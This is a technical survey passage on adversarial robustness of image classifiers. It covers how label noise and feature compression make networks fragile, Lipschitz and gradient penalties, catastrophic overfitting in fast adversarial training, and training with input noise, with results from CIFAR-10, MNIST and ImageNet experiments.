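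The proof takes a region C that contains a share μ of all inputs and covers it with N balls of radius ρ/2, so any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. At least half of the inputs in C belong to one class, say cats, and the proof considers only those inputs.

Some balls may contain so few cats that a mislabelled one is unlikely to land there. The proof discards every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the cats in C. Since there are N balls, the discarded ones together hold at most half of these cats. The remaining balls hold at least half of the cats, which is at least a quarter of all inputs in C.

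Each training cat from C lands in a given remaining ball with probability at least 1/(2N), and has a wrong label with probability η. The chance that k training cats leave this ball without a mislabelled one is at most (1 − η/(2N))^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With enough data, every remaining ball therefore contains a mislabelled cat. Specifically, if the number of training examples is at least

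(8N / (μη)) · log(2N/δ),

this happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

The classifier fits the training set exactly, so it gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled cat. Every other cat in the same ball is within ρ of that point, so it has an adversarial example. The adversarial risk is therefore at least μ/4. The factor of 1/4 comes from choices in the proof. Discarding fewer balls and treating both classes alike brings the bound close to μ, but requires more data.

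The proof does not depend on the classifier's architecture, its training method or its behaviour away from the mislabelled points. An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues applied only when the inputs formed dense clusters that each contained a single class. Paleka and Sanyal removed that assumption.

The weakness of the result is how many balls it can require. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, ρ is 0.01, 10% of the labels are wrong and δ is 0.05. In one dimension, 100 balls are enough, and the formula requires about 66,000 examples. In two dimensions, with distance measured as the largest change in either coordinate, the numbers rise to 10,000 balls and 10 million examples. For pictures with 784 pixels and ρ = 0.2, covering every possibility takes 5^784 balls, or about 10^548. Paleka and Sanyal give an even larger rough estimate of 10^784 examples, compared with the 50,000 used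 in the MNIST experiments they wanted to explain.

Covering only realistic pictures takes fewer balls, but this still doesn't explain the experiments. Paleka and Sanyal checked it against results for a DenseNet121, a 121-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its error under attack was about 80% both when 70% of the labels were wrong and the attacker could change each pixel by 0.001, and when 10% were wrong and the attacker could change each pixel by 0.004. If the data varies in k dimensions, the theorem predicts that a fourfold larger attack makes up for a sevenfold lower noise rate only when 4^k = 7. This gives k = 1.4, which is far too low for photographs.

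A better proof of the same kind cannot close the gap. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal showed that a classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples exactly while its adversarial risk approaches zero as d grows. The classifier gives the true class everywhere except at the mislabelled points. Random inputs on a sphere lie far apart, so an attacker can hardly ever reach one of these points. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 dimensions, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The classifier is hard to attack even though it jumps at every mislabelled point and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

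The damage seen in practice must therefore depend partly on how networks fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in a plane. To fit a mislabelled point, one classifier changes its decision only at that point. Another uses a T-shaped region, which is narrow on the line but spreads out just above it. Both are accurate on the line, but with the T-shaped regions a small upward push moves many correctly labelled points into the wrong class. About 1/η training examples are then enough to put a constant share of inputs at risk. Their experiments also found this type of behaviour in real networks. They conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of neurons.

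### Human mistakes do less damage

To compare human mistakes with uniform noise, Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that other researchers had relabelled by taking the majority vote of three people for each picture. About 9% of the new CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the new CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks until they fitted these labels exactly. They trained other networks on the original labels, and others on labels with the same proportions of uniform noise. They then attacked all the networks with increasingly large changes to the pictures.

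On both datasets, uniform noise made the networks easier to fool than human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual pictures. They used a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a network does on a picture when training leaves that picture out. Pictures that people had mislabelled scored higher than average, which suggests that few other pictures resemble them. A spike around an isolated picture puts few other inputs at risk.

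They proved a simple version of this. Suppose half of all inputs fall into A common groups, and the other half are spread over a much larger number B of rare groups. If labels are flipped at random across all the groups, every classifier that fits the labels has a large adversarial risk once there are enough examples. If the same number of flips is confined to the rare groups, some classifier fits the labels with an adversarial risk of order A/B. With 10 common groups and 1,000 rare ones, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

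Another reason confusion between look-alikes may do less harm than uniform noise is that it places wrong labels where two classes already meet, and inputs there are easy to push across the boundary anyway. For both reasons, an experiment with 12% uniform noise probably overstates the harm from ImageNet's mistakes, if ImageNet's training labels are about as inaccurate as its validation labels. The result that uniform noise is nearly as harmful as deliberate sabotage means that it puts at least half as many inputs at risk as sabotage does, provided that the changes to the inputs can be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

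### Fragility without label noise

Wrong labels cannot be the whole cause of adversarial examples. CIFAR-10's test labels are more than 99% correct, and its training labels are probably similar, yet a tiny change to an image fooled the ResNet-56 described at the start.

Fitting the data exactly can do harm even when every label is right. Donhauser and colleagues proved this for linear regression and linear classification in high dimensions in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021). Penalizing large weights, which keeps the model from fitting the data exactly, lowered the error under attack. Because the proofs cover only linear models, they don't establish how large the effect is in deep networks.

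Researchers at the University of Iowa blame feature compression, meaning that a network bases its decision on only a small part of the information in its input. *Trust but Verify* (2019) presented an early version of this idea and proposed a defence in which a second model reconstructs an input from the classifier's output. A large mismatch between the reconstruction and the actual input reveals an attack.

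In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a network's robustness can fall to 1/√d of the best possible classifier's when the input has d dimensions.

A simple example shows how such a factor can arise. Let every coordinate of an input be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The two inputs are 2√d apart, so the best classifier tolerates any change shorter than √d. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate is just as accurate, but a change of size 1 can move an input to its decision boundary. With 3,072 coordinates, this classifier is 55 times less robust because its margin is small compared with the distance between the classes. It has no wrong labels to fit, and it isn't steep, since its output changes exactly as much as the first coordinate.

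In a University of Iowa statement (2026), Lu calls fragility "a mathematical consequence" of networks using a small subset of the meaningful features. The result shows how much compression can reduce robustness, but not that it explains every fragile network. The same researchers gave a shorter version of the work the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

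Other work supports parts of this account. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested various architectures on image datasets with a wide range of input dimensions and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the dimension increased. They leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks, whereas the Iowa account attributes the effect to the networks.

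Barsbey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied compression of the weights instead of the input features. They found that networks whose weights are easy to compress, for example because a few directions dominate each weight matrix, are easier to attack, even after training on adversarial examples. Label noise could still be an additional cause, because adding uniform label noise in the Paleka and Sanyal experiments made networks easier to fool while the architecture and the pictures stayed the same.

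### Stopping early, cleaning labels and changing the loss

Networks become steeper during training, so stopping earlier should leave them smoother. Khromov and Singh measured the slope of a network with one hidden layer of 256 units as it trained on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 correctly labelled short signals in ten classes. The slope was 0.37 before training, 8.0 after 5,000 passes through the data, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000.

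These labels were correct, so slopes can grow even when there are no mistakes to memorise. On noisy data there is another reason to stop training early, because the theorem of Haas and colleagues applies only once a model has fitted part of the noise. They note that kernel methods with a well-chosen penalty predict well on the same data without fitting the noise.

In the label-shuffling experiment, a network large enough to memorise the shuffled labels was smoother when fewer labels were shuffled. This suggests that cleaning the labels could make such a network smoother. If a network is too small to memorise the shuffled labels, partial cleaning can make it less smooth, because the network becomes able to fit the labels and its slope rises as it starts to do so.

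Finding the wrong labels is difficult too. Guo looked at the 1,892 ImageNet validation pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of the 1,833 with a definite verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Deleting all 1,833 would remove about 700 correctly labelled pictures and still leave roughly four-fifths of the dataset's wrong labels in place. Some of those 700 are the hard cases that a classifier most needs to learn.

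The loss, the quantity that training minimises, also affects the slope. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, keeps falling as the score for the labelled class rises, even after that class has the highest score. Squared error is lowest when the outputs match fixed targets, such as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. On MNIST1D with correct labels, Khromov and Singh measured slightly lower slopes with squared error than with cross-entropy. Converting the cross-entropy scores to probabilities reduced the slope dramatically, so much of the steepness comes from the scale of the scores. Anyone comparing slopes between losses therefore needs to state whether they measured scores or probabilities.

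Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments in which networks trained on adversarial examples did not memorise wrong labels. Dropout and weight decay, two common techniques, lower the measured slope without altered inputs. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero. When Khromov and Singh increased either one in a 20-layer ResNet trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the slope fell.

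## Penalising steepness during training

Weight decay makes a network smoother only indirectly. A penalty aimed at steepness adds its own term to the training loss, so that training minimises

average loss on the examples + λ · (a measure of steepness).

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises steepness. Nobody can compute the true Lipschitz constant of a large network, so practical penalties act on substitutes that are easier to compute, either slopes at sampled points or the sizes of the weight matrices.

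| Penalty | Term added to the loss | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared input gradient | average of ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖² | training points |
| Gradient penalty | average of (‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − 1)² | sampled points |
| Jacobian norm | average of ‖J(x)‖²_F | training points |
| Parseval term | sum over layers of ‖WᵀW − I‖_F | whole function |
| Squared spectral norms | ½ · sum over layers of ‖W‖² | whole function |
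| Product of spectral norms | ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ | whole function |

Here ℓ is the loss, f the network's output, J its Jacobian, W a weight matrix and I the identity matrix. The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

### Slopes at the training points

Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight. Carried one step further back, to the input, it also gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. Reducing that slope during training requires computing how it depends on the weights. This takes another pass through the network, so the method is called double backpropagation. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1992.

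The gradient penalty comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces pictures and another, the critic, scores them. The theory behind one version requires the critic to have a limited Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues report that earlier work enforced this by clipping every weight to a small range, which could make gradients vanish or explode. The gradient penalty instead pushes the critic's slope towards 1, penalising slopes that are too shallow as well as those that are too steep.

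A Jacobian penalty applies to the slopes of all the outputs. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16, and the spectral norm is 3. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, or 1,000 passes for an ImageNet classifier. Oberman and Calder (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Converge and Generalize*, suggest penalising the slope of the loss instead, which takes one pass.

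### Sizes of the weight matrices

If WᵀW = I, multiplying by W changes no vector's length, so the layer has a spectral norm of 1. The Parseval term pushes each matrix towards this condition without enforcing it. If the term equals e for some layer, that layer's spectral norm is at most √(1 + e). With e = 0.1 in each of ten layers, the product bound is 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. (Some architectures satisfy the condition exactly.)

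Yoshida and Miyato proposed penalising the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms, which differs from penalising the product of the norms. Two layers with norms 10 and 0.1 have a product of 1 and a sum of squares of 100.01. In a ReLU network, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the function and the product unchanged, but reduces the sum of squares to 2. Penalising the sum therefore favours layers with similar norms as well as a low upper bound on the network's steepness.

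These penalties act on the whole function because the same matrices process every input. After training, the product of the matrices' norms is a valid Lipschitz bound, however well the penalty worked. The product is also a valid bound for a network trained with a penalty on sampled slopes, but it may be large because that penalty doesn't act directly on the norms.

### Between the samples

Suppose the training inputs are the points k/N between 0 and 1, for whole numbers k, and every label is 0. The function

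f(x) = A(1 − cos(2πNx))

equals 0 at every training point, and its slope there is 0 too. Both the training error and the gradient penalty are therefore zero. A quarter of the way from one training point to the next, however, the slope reaches 2πNA. With N = 100 and A = 0.1, that is about 63. With N = 10,000 it is about 6,300, so a larger dataset doesn't rule out such functions.

Measuring the slope at new random points would reveal this function's steepness, since its average squared slope is about 2,000. However, a finite number of random points cannot rule out a narrower spike.

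Ordinary training need not make a network much steeper elsewhere than at its training points. In Khromov and Singh's toy problem, the steepest slope found anywhere was only 6% above the steepest at a training point. But one common training method regularly produces networks that behave well at the points checked during training and badly close by.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training replaces each training picture with an altered version that raises the loss, and keeps the original label. The aim is to minimise the average over the training set of

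max ℓ(x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ of at most ε in any pixel.

Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so training uses an attack that approximates it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back into the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ). Both find a loss no higher than the true maximum. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss itself is low.

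If the loss is linear throughout the allowed range, the single-step attack finds the highest loss in that range, which is ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute slopes over all pixels. Training on single-step examples is then the same as training on the original pictures with a gradient penalty.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers this way with ε = 8/255. The plain single-step method gave 85.18% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under a PGD attack. Starting the step from a random point in the allowed range raised accuracy under attack to 44.01%, and lengthening the step slightly to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. A step of 16/255 returned it to 0.00%. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

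Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such failure in an 18-layer ResNet. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become accurate at the points FGSM reached in its single step, but it misclassified other points within the same distance of the input.

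They attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the slope of the loss at a picture and its slope at a random point in the allowed range. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and 0 if the two slopes are perpendicular. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. The slope at the picture then gives almost no information about where the loss is high, so a single step no longer finds the damaging changes.

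The same failure occurred in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the picture. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the failure to individual filters.

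Pan (2026) examined the collapse at shorter intervals in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the single-step and multi-step attacks had started to diverge 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. This order supports the explanation based on local linearity.

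Pan also compared the weights during the collapse with their running average over recent training steps, which stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Since the loss is nearly flat along this path, minimising it does little to move the weights back toward the average. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a different account, in which the network overfits to the attack pattern as if it were a trigger planted in the data. The two accounts are compatible, since the first describes how the weights move and the second describes what the network learns.

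### Cures and what they cost

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing multi-step attacks to change every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, which removes the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the usual method. They concluded that a random start works mainly because it shortens the average change, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. When training stopped early, a plain single step shortened to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.35% compared with 45.60%). Neither method fully solves the problem. With a random start, robustness still collapsed to 0% at ε = 10/255.

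Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalises the loss of linearity directly, by adding

λ · average of [1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η))],

where η is a random change within the allowed range. This term ignores how steep the loss is and penalises only changes in the slope's direction. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), comparing the network's outputs instead of its slopes halves GradAlign's training time, and adding noise to the pictures is enough to prevent the collapse without any penalty.

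*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that single-step training is also more stable when used to fine-tune a pretrained network, although it still collapsed at ε = 16/255 when all weights could change. *SORA* (2026) describes another family of fixes, which adapt the size of the attack step during training.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

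| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single step | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 1,996 s |
| Random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 1,902 s |
| Wider random start (N-FGSM) | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 5,612 s |
| Penalty on non-linearity (ELLE) | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 2,943 s |
| Removing label information (LIET) | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 2,605 s |
| Multi-step with averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 7,027 s |

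The plain method scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best on a validation set during training, and those weights can come from before a collapse. The large spread for ELLE suggests that its penalty didn't prevent the collapse in every run. GradAlign is barely more accurate than a wider random start and takes nearly three times as long. Single-step training is meant to save time, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of larger pictures, GradAlign took longer than multi-step training and was less robust.

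Pan's newer method penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs for a picture and for its altered version, which in effect measures the slope over a finite distance. A second term spreads these differences over many directions. If accuracy under attack on the validation set drops more than 8 points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. It reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of multi-step training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for multi-step training with averaged weights.

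The reset occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the other datasets, so the penalties account for most of the accuracy. But the timing of the reset mattered a great deal. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one pass through the data and reduced the final accuracy from 50.61% to 7.94%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, the network lost its robustness on the test set but stayed robust on the validation set, so no reset based on validation results could have detected the loss.

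### What a Lipschitz penalty does with wrong labels

Oberman and Calder studied a penalty on the true Lipschitz constant. Their objective is

average loss on the examples + λ · max(Lip(u) − L₀, 0),

where u is the function to be learned and L₀ is an amount of steepness that costs nothing. Their theorems assume that the inputs fill an m-dimensional surface with no gaps, and that u minimises the objective exactly.

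With clean labels, the function u₀ that gives the true labels has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₀. Its loss and its penalty are both zero, so any minimiser u must also fit every label and have a constant of at most L₀. Take a new input at distance r from the nearest training point. Between the two points, u and u₀ can each change by at most L₀r, and they agree at the training point, so they differ by at most 2L₀r at the new input. As n grows, the training points fill the surface and r shrinks. With high probability, the largest error anywhere on the surface is at most of order

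L₀ · (log n / n)^(1/m).

The minimiser therefore converges to the true labels, but slowly if m is large. With m = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

With corrupted labels, the label function is steeper than L₀ allows, so fitting it exactly incurs a penalty. The minimisers then converge to the function that best balances average loss against steepness over the whole data distribution. In general this function matches neither the corrupted labels nor the true ones. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, the minimisers' average squared distance from this function shrinks at least as fast as (log n / n)^(1/(m+2)), up to constants.

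A small calculation shows why the balance can correct wrong labels. Suppose the true label is −1 everywhere, 10% of the labels are wrongly +1, and each wrong label has correctly labelled neighbours at distance r. Let the function be −1 except for a spike of height h at each wrong label. With squared error and L₀ = 0, the objective is 0.1(2 − h)² + λh/r, which is lowest at h = 2 − 5λ/r, or at h = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.02 and r = 0.1, the best height is 1, which takes the function halfway to the wrong label. When r is 0.05 or less, the best height is 0, so the function matches the true label everywhere.

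Oberman and Calder describe a similar case, in which a dataset contains 100 slightly altered copies of each picture and a small share p of the labels are flipped. They expect the penalised solution to stay close to the original function and to have a training loss of about p. Such a solution does not fit the noise, so the law of robustness does not require it to be steep.

A penalty on the average squared slope is less effective than one on the maximum slope. It corrected wrong labels less well in their one-dimensional illustration, and they report that the difference grows with dimension. The geometry of a spike may explain this. In three dimensions, making a spike ten times narrower multiplies its squared slope by 100 but divides its volume by 1,000, so its contribution to the average falls tenfold. A network can therefore fit wrong labels with almost no penalty by making the spikes narrow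 enough.

These theorems treat u as any Lipschitz function, without accounting for how a network's weights produce it, so they don't show that training finds the minimiser. In practice, the penalty uses the largest slope in each batch, which is only a lower bound on Lip(u). The proof for corrupted labels also assumes that the label function has a finite Lipschitz constant. If labels flip independently at random, the Lipschitz constant needed to fit them grows without limit as the data become denser, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that case.

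### Label noise inside adversarial training

Adversarial training can introduce label noise even when every original label is right. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat a picture's label as a draw from a distribution, such as the answers many annotators would give. Altering a picture can make it more ambiguous, but adversarial training keeps the old label. Suppose all annotators would call the original picture a cat, but 10% would call the altered one something else. Labelling all such altered pictures as cats then amounts to at least about 10% label noise.

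They proved a lower bound on this noise for an attack that takes one gradient step away from the assigned label, computed from the true label probabilities. Apart from a sampling error that vanishes with more data, the share of wrong labels is at least

(ε/2)(1 − q)(s/L) − (ε²/4)S.

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label on the original pictures, and L is the local Lipschitz constant of that probability. The numbers s and S are the smallest and largest curvatures of the probability near the picture, and the proof requires s to be positive. For small ε the bound grows with the size of the attack and with the ambiguity of the original pictures, but it proves nothing if q is 1.

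To test the idea, Dong and colleagues used an attack to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, by up to 16/255, and then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The test error fell and later rose markedly, a sign of overfitting. Neither the original pictures nor pictures with much larger random Gaussian noise (80/255) produced this rise, so the effect depends on the direction of the changes. It also weakened when they used smaller attacks or kept only the least ambiguous pictures.

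This noise is milder than a flipped label, because the old label may still be the most likely one for the altered picture. Dong and colleagues measured test error, not slopes, so their experiments don't show that the noise makes networks steeper. They use the noise to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually late in training. They reduced the decline by replacing the inherited labels with probabilities predicted by an adversarially trained network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevents the sudden collapse but not this slow decline, so the two problems need separate remedies.

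### Making the product bound tight

The product of spectral norms is usually far above the true Lipschitz constant, but Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* that penalising the product brings the two close together.

The earlier matrices A, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and B, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), have a product bound of 9, although together they only triple every length. Replacing each matrix by √3 times the identity gives the same combined function and lowers the product bound to exactly 3. An ordinary loss is the same for both versions, but a penalty on the product bound favours the second. In general, the bound is exact if each matrix stretches all directions equally, because each matrix then stretches its input by the full amount, whatever the input's direction.

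Kuang and colleagues proved this for networks that have no activation functions and whose layers combine to the identity. For these networks, the product is smallest exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally, and the bound is then tight. In networks with activations, they identify two more reasons the bound can be loose. First, some units never switch on. For example, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is 0 for every x, but its product bound is a million. Second, biases, the constants added before each activation, can make units cancel, as in sin(x) + sin(x + π) = 0. They therefore use pairs of sine and cosine units, which are never both flat at the same input and need no biases.

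On MNIST they compared the product with the steepest slope that a search over pairs of inputs could find:

| Training | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 187 | 59 | 1.70% |
| With penalty, λ = 0.01 | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.41% |

The penalised network's true constant must lie between 5.18 and 5.69, so the bound is at most 10% too high. The penalty also made the function itself at least ten times less steep, since the unpenalised network's constant is at least 59. Under a PGD attack at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the error rate fell from 13.04% to 4.90%. Tsuzuku and colleagues had seen the bound tighten similarly when they took the product into account during training.

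The theory only partly explains this tightness. For networks with one hidden layer of sine and cosine units and a first matrix of full rank, Kuang and colleagues proved that the true constant is at least the product divided by (√2 · κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch of that matrix. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, this result guaranteed a constant of at least 0.82, while the search found 5.84, equal to the product. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments on small problems. In their comparison of activation functions, ReLU generally gave the loosest bounds and the worst fit.

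### Letting the learning rate decay

*Step by Step* (Sung, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) limits steepness by controlling the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each training step moves the weights, without adding a penalty. At step t, the method keeps the movement of each weight matrix below 2C · g(t)/N, where N is the number of examples, C is a chosen constant and g is a function that eventually decays to zero. If the sum of g over all steps is finite, the total movement is finite too. Each matrix's spectral norm is then at most its starting value plus that total, and the product of these limits bounds the steepness of the whole network.

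For example, take N = 1,000 and C = 1, keep g at 1 for 500 steps and then let it shrink exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step. Each matrix can then move by only about 1 in total, however long training continues. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of w ≥ d tanh units, Sung and colleagues showed that the Lipschitz constant is at most

(K · √(w/d) + total movement)²,

with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−w), where K is a constant that depends on the random starting weights. Their result assumes that the starting weights are independent of the data, that the activation function is differentiable, which excludes ReLU, and that each step uses the whole training set with squared error. The bound still grows in proportion to the width w, and its value is unknown unless someone works out K.

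The guarantee works much like stopping training early, because the weights can move only a limited distance. On noisy data, a network limited in this way may be unable to fit the wrong labels, and the theorem doesn't promise a low training error. Sung and colleagues proved that if the learning rate stays constant for long enough before it decays, training still moves at the usual speed towards a point where the loss is locally flat, though the loss there may be high. The guarantee relies on the decay, but in their experiments, networks trained at a constant rate were about as smooth as those trained with the decay.

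## Adding random noise to the inputs

Training on noisy inputs smooths a network without the extra passes that a slope penalty needs to compute the slopes. Each training step adds new random noise to every picture but keeps the picture's label, which pushes the network towards giving nearly the same answer throughout a small region around the picture. This deliberate input noise is unrelated to wrong labels.

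### How noise becomes a slope penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the connection. Take one input x, one output f(x), a label y and squared error. The noise ξ has mean zero and variance η². For small ξ,

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξf′(x) + ½ξ²f″(x).

Subtracting y, squaring and averaging over the noise gives, to order η²,

(f(x) − y)² + η²f′(x)² + η²(f(x) − y)f″(x).

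The first term is the ordinary error and the second penalises steepness. The third can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. The function with the lowest squared error returns the average label at each input, and small noise shifts this function only by an amount of order η². Averaged over the labels at x, the difference f(x) − y is therefore of order η² too, which makes the third term of order η⁴. Training then minimises

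average squared error + η² · average of f′(x)².

With many inputs and outputs, f′(x)² becomes the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, so the noise acts like a Jacobian penalty with λ = η². This argument requires enough data for the labels at each input to average out, and a network flexible enough to represent that average.

With cross-entropy, the weight of the penalty depends on the probability p that the network outputs. Bishop's formula divides the squared slope of p by p(1 − p). The result equals p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the score that the network converts into p. The weight on the score's squared slope is therefore 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so noise does little to flatten the score where the network is already confident.

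The approximation fails when the function bends within the range of the noise. For example, the earlier function 0.1(1 − cos(200πx)) fits its labels exactly and is flat at every training point but steep in between. Bishop's formula predicts that noise adds nothing to its error, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 raises the average squared error to about 0.015, because it moves the inputs into the gaps where the function rises. In this case, training with noise penalizes steepness that a penalty at the training points misses. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, related Gaussian noise to the heat equation and found that the quality of such approximations depends on how smooth the network is globally.

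*An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the effect of input noise without assuming that the noise is small. In effect, the network learns a blurred version of the target, in which each value is an average over the noise. If the label jumps from −1 to +1 at some point and the inputs are evenly spread, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the jump into a ramp with a slope of at most 8. But training needs many more passes through the data to average out the noise.

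### Random and directed changes

In many dimensions, a network can be insensitive to random noise but still sensitive to a disturbance in a particular direction. A random disturbance of length 5 in 3,072 dimensions is spread across all of them, so it typically moves a point by only 5/√3072, or about 0.09, along any given direction. If a flat decision boundary lies 0.5 away, the random disturbance has less than a 1 in 50 million chance of crossing it, while a disturbance of the same length aimed directly at the boundary moves the point the full 5 and easily crosses it.

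Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved a general bound. Let a flat boundary lie at distance ε from an input with n dimensions, and draw a random change uniformly from a ball of radius δ. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap, which fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²). The formula is the volume of that half-ball divided by the volume of the whole ball. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 5, it gives about 1 in 10 million for CIFAR-10 and less than 10^−328 for ImageNet pictures with 150,528 numbers.

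They then built a model in which accuracy, fragility and resistance to noise occur together. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier splits the space with a flat boundary halfway between them. With ε = 0.1, n = 3,072 and points spread evenly through the balls, their bounds give the following:

- The classifier is wrong on at most about 1 point in 10 million.
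- A directed change of length 0.2 can move all but about 1 point in 10 million across the boundary.
- A random change of up to 0.5 leads to a wrong answer at most 0.1% of the time.

The balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.1 from the boundary. The classifier's score can be the distance to the boundary, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the classifier isn't steep. Sutton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples can arise without large Jacobians. They also showed that the small gap between typical points and the boundary hides the weakness. In a variant where two half-balls touch along their flat faces, the chance that random noise changes a decision stays above a fixed level in any number of dimensions.

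Their experiments compared the two kinds of change on real pictures. They trained small convolutional networks to separate pairs of classes from three datasets, and also used two existing ImageNet classifiers. For each correctly classified picture, they searched along the direction in which the loss rises fastest for the shortest change that fooled the network. They then tried 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball several times as large as that change. The last two columns give the share of the pictures fooled by the search that at least one random change also fooled the network on.

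| Test pictures | Accuracy | Fooled by a directed change | Fooled by random changes, 5 times as long | Fooled by random changes, 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
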